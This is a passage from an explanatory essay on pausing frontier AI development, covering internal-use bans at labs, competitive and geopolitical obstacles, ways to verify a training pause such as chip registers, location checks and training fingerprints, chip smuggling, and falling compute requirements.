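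The share of code written by AI probably overstates the dependence, because people write programs they would otherwise have done without when AI makes them easier to write. But an order to stop all internal use of AI would still disrupt these companies more than the Pentagon's order disrupted most soldiers. Some of their engineers would presumably react like the developers in METR's trial, who declined to do half their work without AI.

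A pause on internal use is therefore easier on researchers if it begins before anyone has used the new model, because they lose only an improvement they were expecting. If it begins six months later, they have to rebuild their work around an older model. Anthropic's 14-day wait has the easier timing because it starts when training ends.

The wait has a different weakness, because it forbids using the new model for one purpose but permits others. Staff may use it for safety research from the first day. An engineer might ask it to repair a program that sorts training data, used by both the safety team and the team building the next model. Whether this breaks the rule depends on the engineer's purpose, which no log records. At ICML, more than a third of reviewers under the rule that allowed some AI use admitted to a use the rule forbade.

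Developers most often cite competition as their reason for not stopping alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each lab does best by racing while the others hold back. As with an employee who evades a ban, the expected cost of cheating is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. If a secret training run would earn $5 billion and the penalty is $20 billion, the chance of detection has to exceed 25% to deter a lab. If the penalty is only $2 billion, even certain detection would not be enough.

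The dilemma may be milder than this, because Altman and Amodei both say they want a joint slowdown. If they mean it, each would rather everyone paused than raced, and races only because he fears the others will. Credible proof that rivals have stopped would then be most of what a pause needs, and large penalties would matter less. Anthropic has set roughly these terms. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company wants the leading labs to take part in any pause and to have a credible way of showing that they have slowed. The article also quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that this is sincere and thinks Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead".

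The state that would have to enforce a pause may not want one. After meeting China's president in September 2026, Trump agreed to share information about AI dangers, but Condon quotes him telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. The US military's wartime use of Claude and the NSA's adoption of Mythos also suggest that the government wants such systems. Such a government might stop commercial training but exempt its own projects, which would be the hardest for inspectors to enter.

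China is the main point of disagreement between Amodei and Lifland. Amodei thinks a pause would risk letting an authoritarian state build powerful AI first. He says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which limits how long the United States could pause alone without losing it. Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research immediately, to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

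Lifland's plan requires more of politicians, but his reasoning holds if safety takes many years, because no American lead is long enough to provide that time. Amodei's plan can work only if one or two years is enough. Nobody knows which of them is right about the time needed, and a government would have to choose between the plans before finding out.

### How inspectors could check

Governments would have several ways to verify a pause on training, each with gaps that the others partly cover.

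They could start by counting chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a handful of firms supply the memory that goes into them. A regulator could record each chip's serial number at the factory and require its owner to report every sale or move. Inspectors would then visit data centres and compare the machines with the register. They would not have to look at every chip. If a share m of a centre's chips is missing and inspectors check n at random, then:

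chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If the owner of 100,000 chips has secretly moved 2,000 of them, a random check of 200 serial numbers has a 98% chance of including at least one missing chip. China also makes AI chips, so a complete register would need its cooperation.

Chips could also report where they are. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, describes a method based on how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's answer within five milliseconds of sending its message, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem closer. The method requires each chip to contain a secret key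 that nobody can copy to another machine.

Satellite pictures and electricity records can reveal an undeclared data centre, but a centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions from outside. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell them apart in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would periodically store a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory, and the developer would keep a full record of its training runs, including the data and settings. Inspectors would take fingerprints from a sample of chips and rerun short stretches of the recorded training to see whether they got the same result. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would suggest a secret one.

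No system for detecting training from chip logs is in general use, and one would need logs that the chips' owner can't falsify. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because the model spends much of that stage producing answers, as it does when serving customers. Developers would also worry that inspectors might leak their methods. A treaty could require inspectors to work on the developer's premises and take away only their finding, but both sides would then have to trust the inspection equipment.

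People inside the companies can see things satellites can't. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, access to its models similar to an employee's. Amodei compares this with the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Inside access is the only one of these methods that could check a ban on internal use, since evaluators can question researchers and read the logs. But evaluators can't see a secret project at a company that hasn't let them in. To find one, governments would have to rely on whistleblowers, and would probably need to protect and reward them.

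Scientific American reports that Anthropic cited arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Under their 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Most of the millions of AI chips are in lawful use, so inspectors would have to monitor how people use them instead of watching their destruction. The treaty also collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

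### Smuggled chips

A register's usefulness depends on how much it covers, and the US export controls on AI chips show how many chips can go untracked. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A range this wide means the US government did not know within a factor of ten how many chips were being smuggled.

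Criminal cases support the view that the trade is large. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, partly by relabeling them with a fictitious brand. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over a scheme involving servers worth about $2.5 billion. Prosecutors allege that they set up dummy servers to deceive auditors while the real ones were in China. If the allegation is true, inspectors who count machines without testing them are easy to fool.

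Nvidia long played down the smuggling of its chips. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, PBS News reported. Huang denies that the company broke export rules.

By a rough calculation, 140,000 smuggled chips would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about five hours if they were all H100s in one data centre, each doing about 400 trillion useful operations a second. The chips are actually of several types and scattered among many buyers, but even 1% of them, 1,400 chips, would reach the limit in three weeks.

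Chip smuggling might be less common under a treaty. The Chinese government has little reason to help enforce American export controls, but MIRI's treaty would make China a party with its own interest in catching violations. The smuggling record is a better guide to how well a pause would work if the United States and its allies tried to impose it on everyone else. It also suggests starting the register early, since nobody can reliably trace chips that have already disappeared.

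### Cheaper training

Even a perfect register would gradually become less effective, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months.

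MIRI's treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At the same speed as before, those chips would need about five years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, so a small group could not secretly reach the limit in any reasonable time. But if the computing power needed for the same performance kept halving for two more years, it would fall to an eighth, and the 16 chips could train a system that performs as well in about seven and a half months. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit to restrict systems with the same performance, and each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses and universities under the rules.

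The erosion may be slower than this for small groups. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most efficiency gains appear only in very large training runs, so someone with 16 chips would benefit much less than a frontier developer. But small groups can cheaply train a model on a better model's answers, and a pause that left existing models in use would still allow this.

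If companies pause large training runs but keep making their methods more efficient and buying chips, they can make a bigger jump when they resume. Critics of pauses often raise this objection, and it is a good one against a pause on training alone. Lifland's low estimate for Anthropic's six weeks relies on the same effect over a much shorter time.

MIRI proposes banning the research too. That would close the gap in principle, but a researcher can work on training methods with only a few chips and a handful of colleagues. Inspectors can't observe ideas directly, so they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and researchers' willingness to obey. After several years, a pause that began as a limit on a few enormous data centres would depend increasingly on a written rule about what people may work on.
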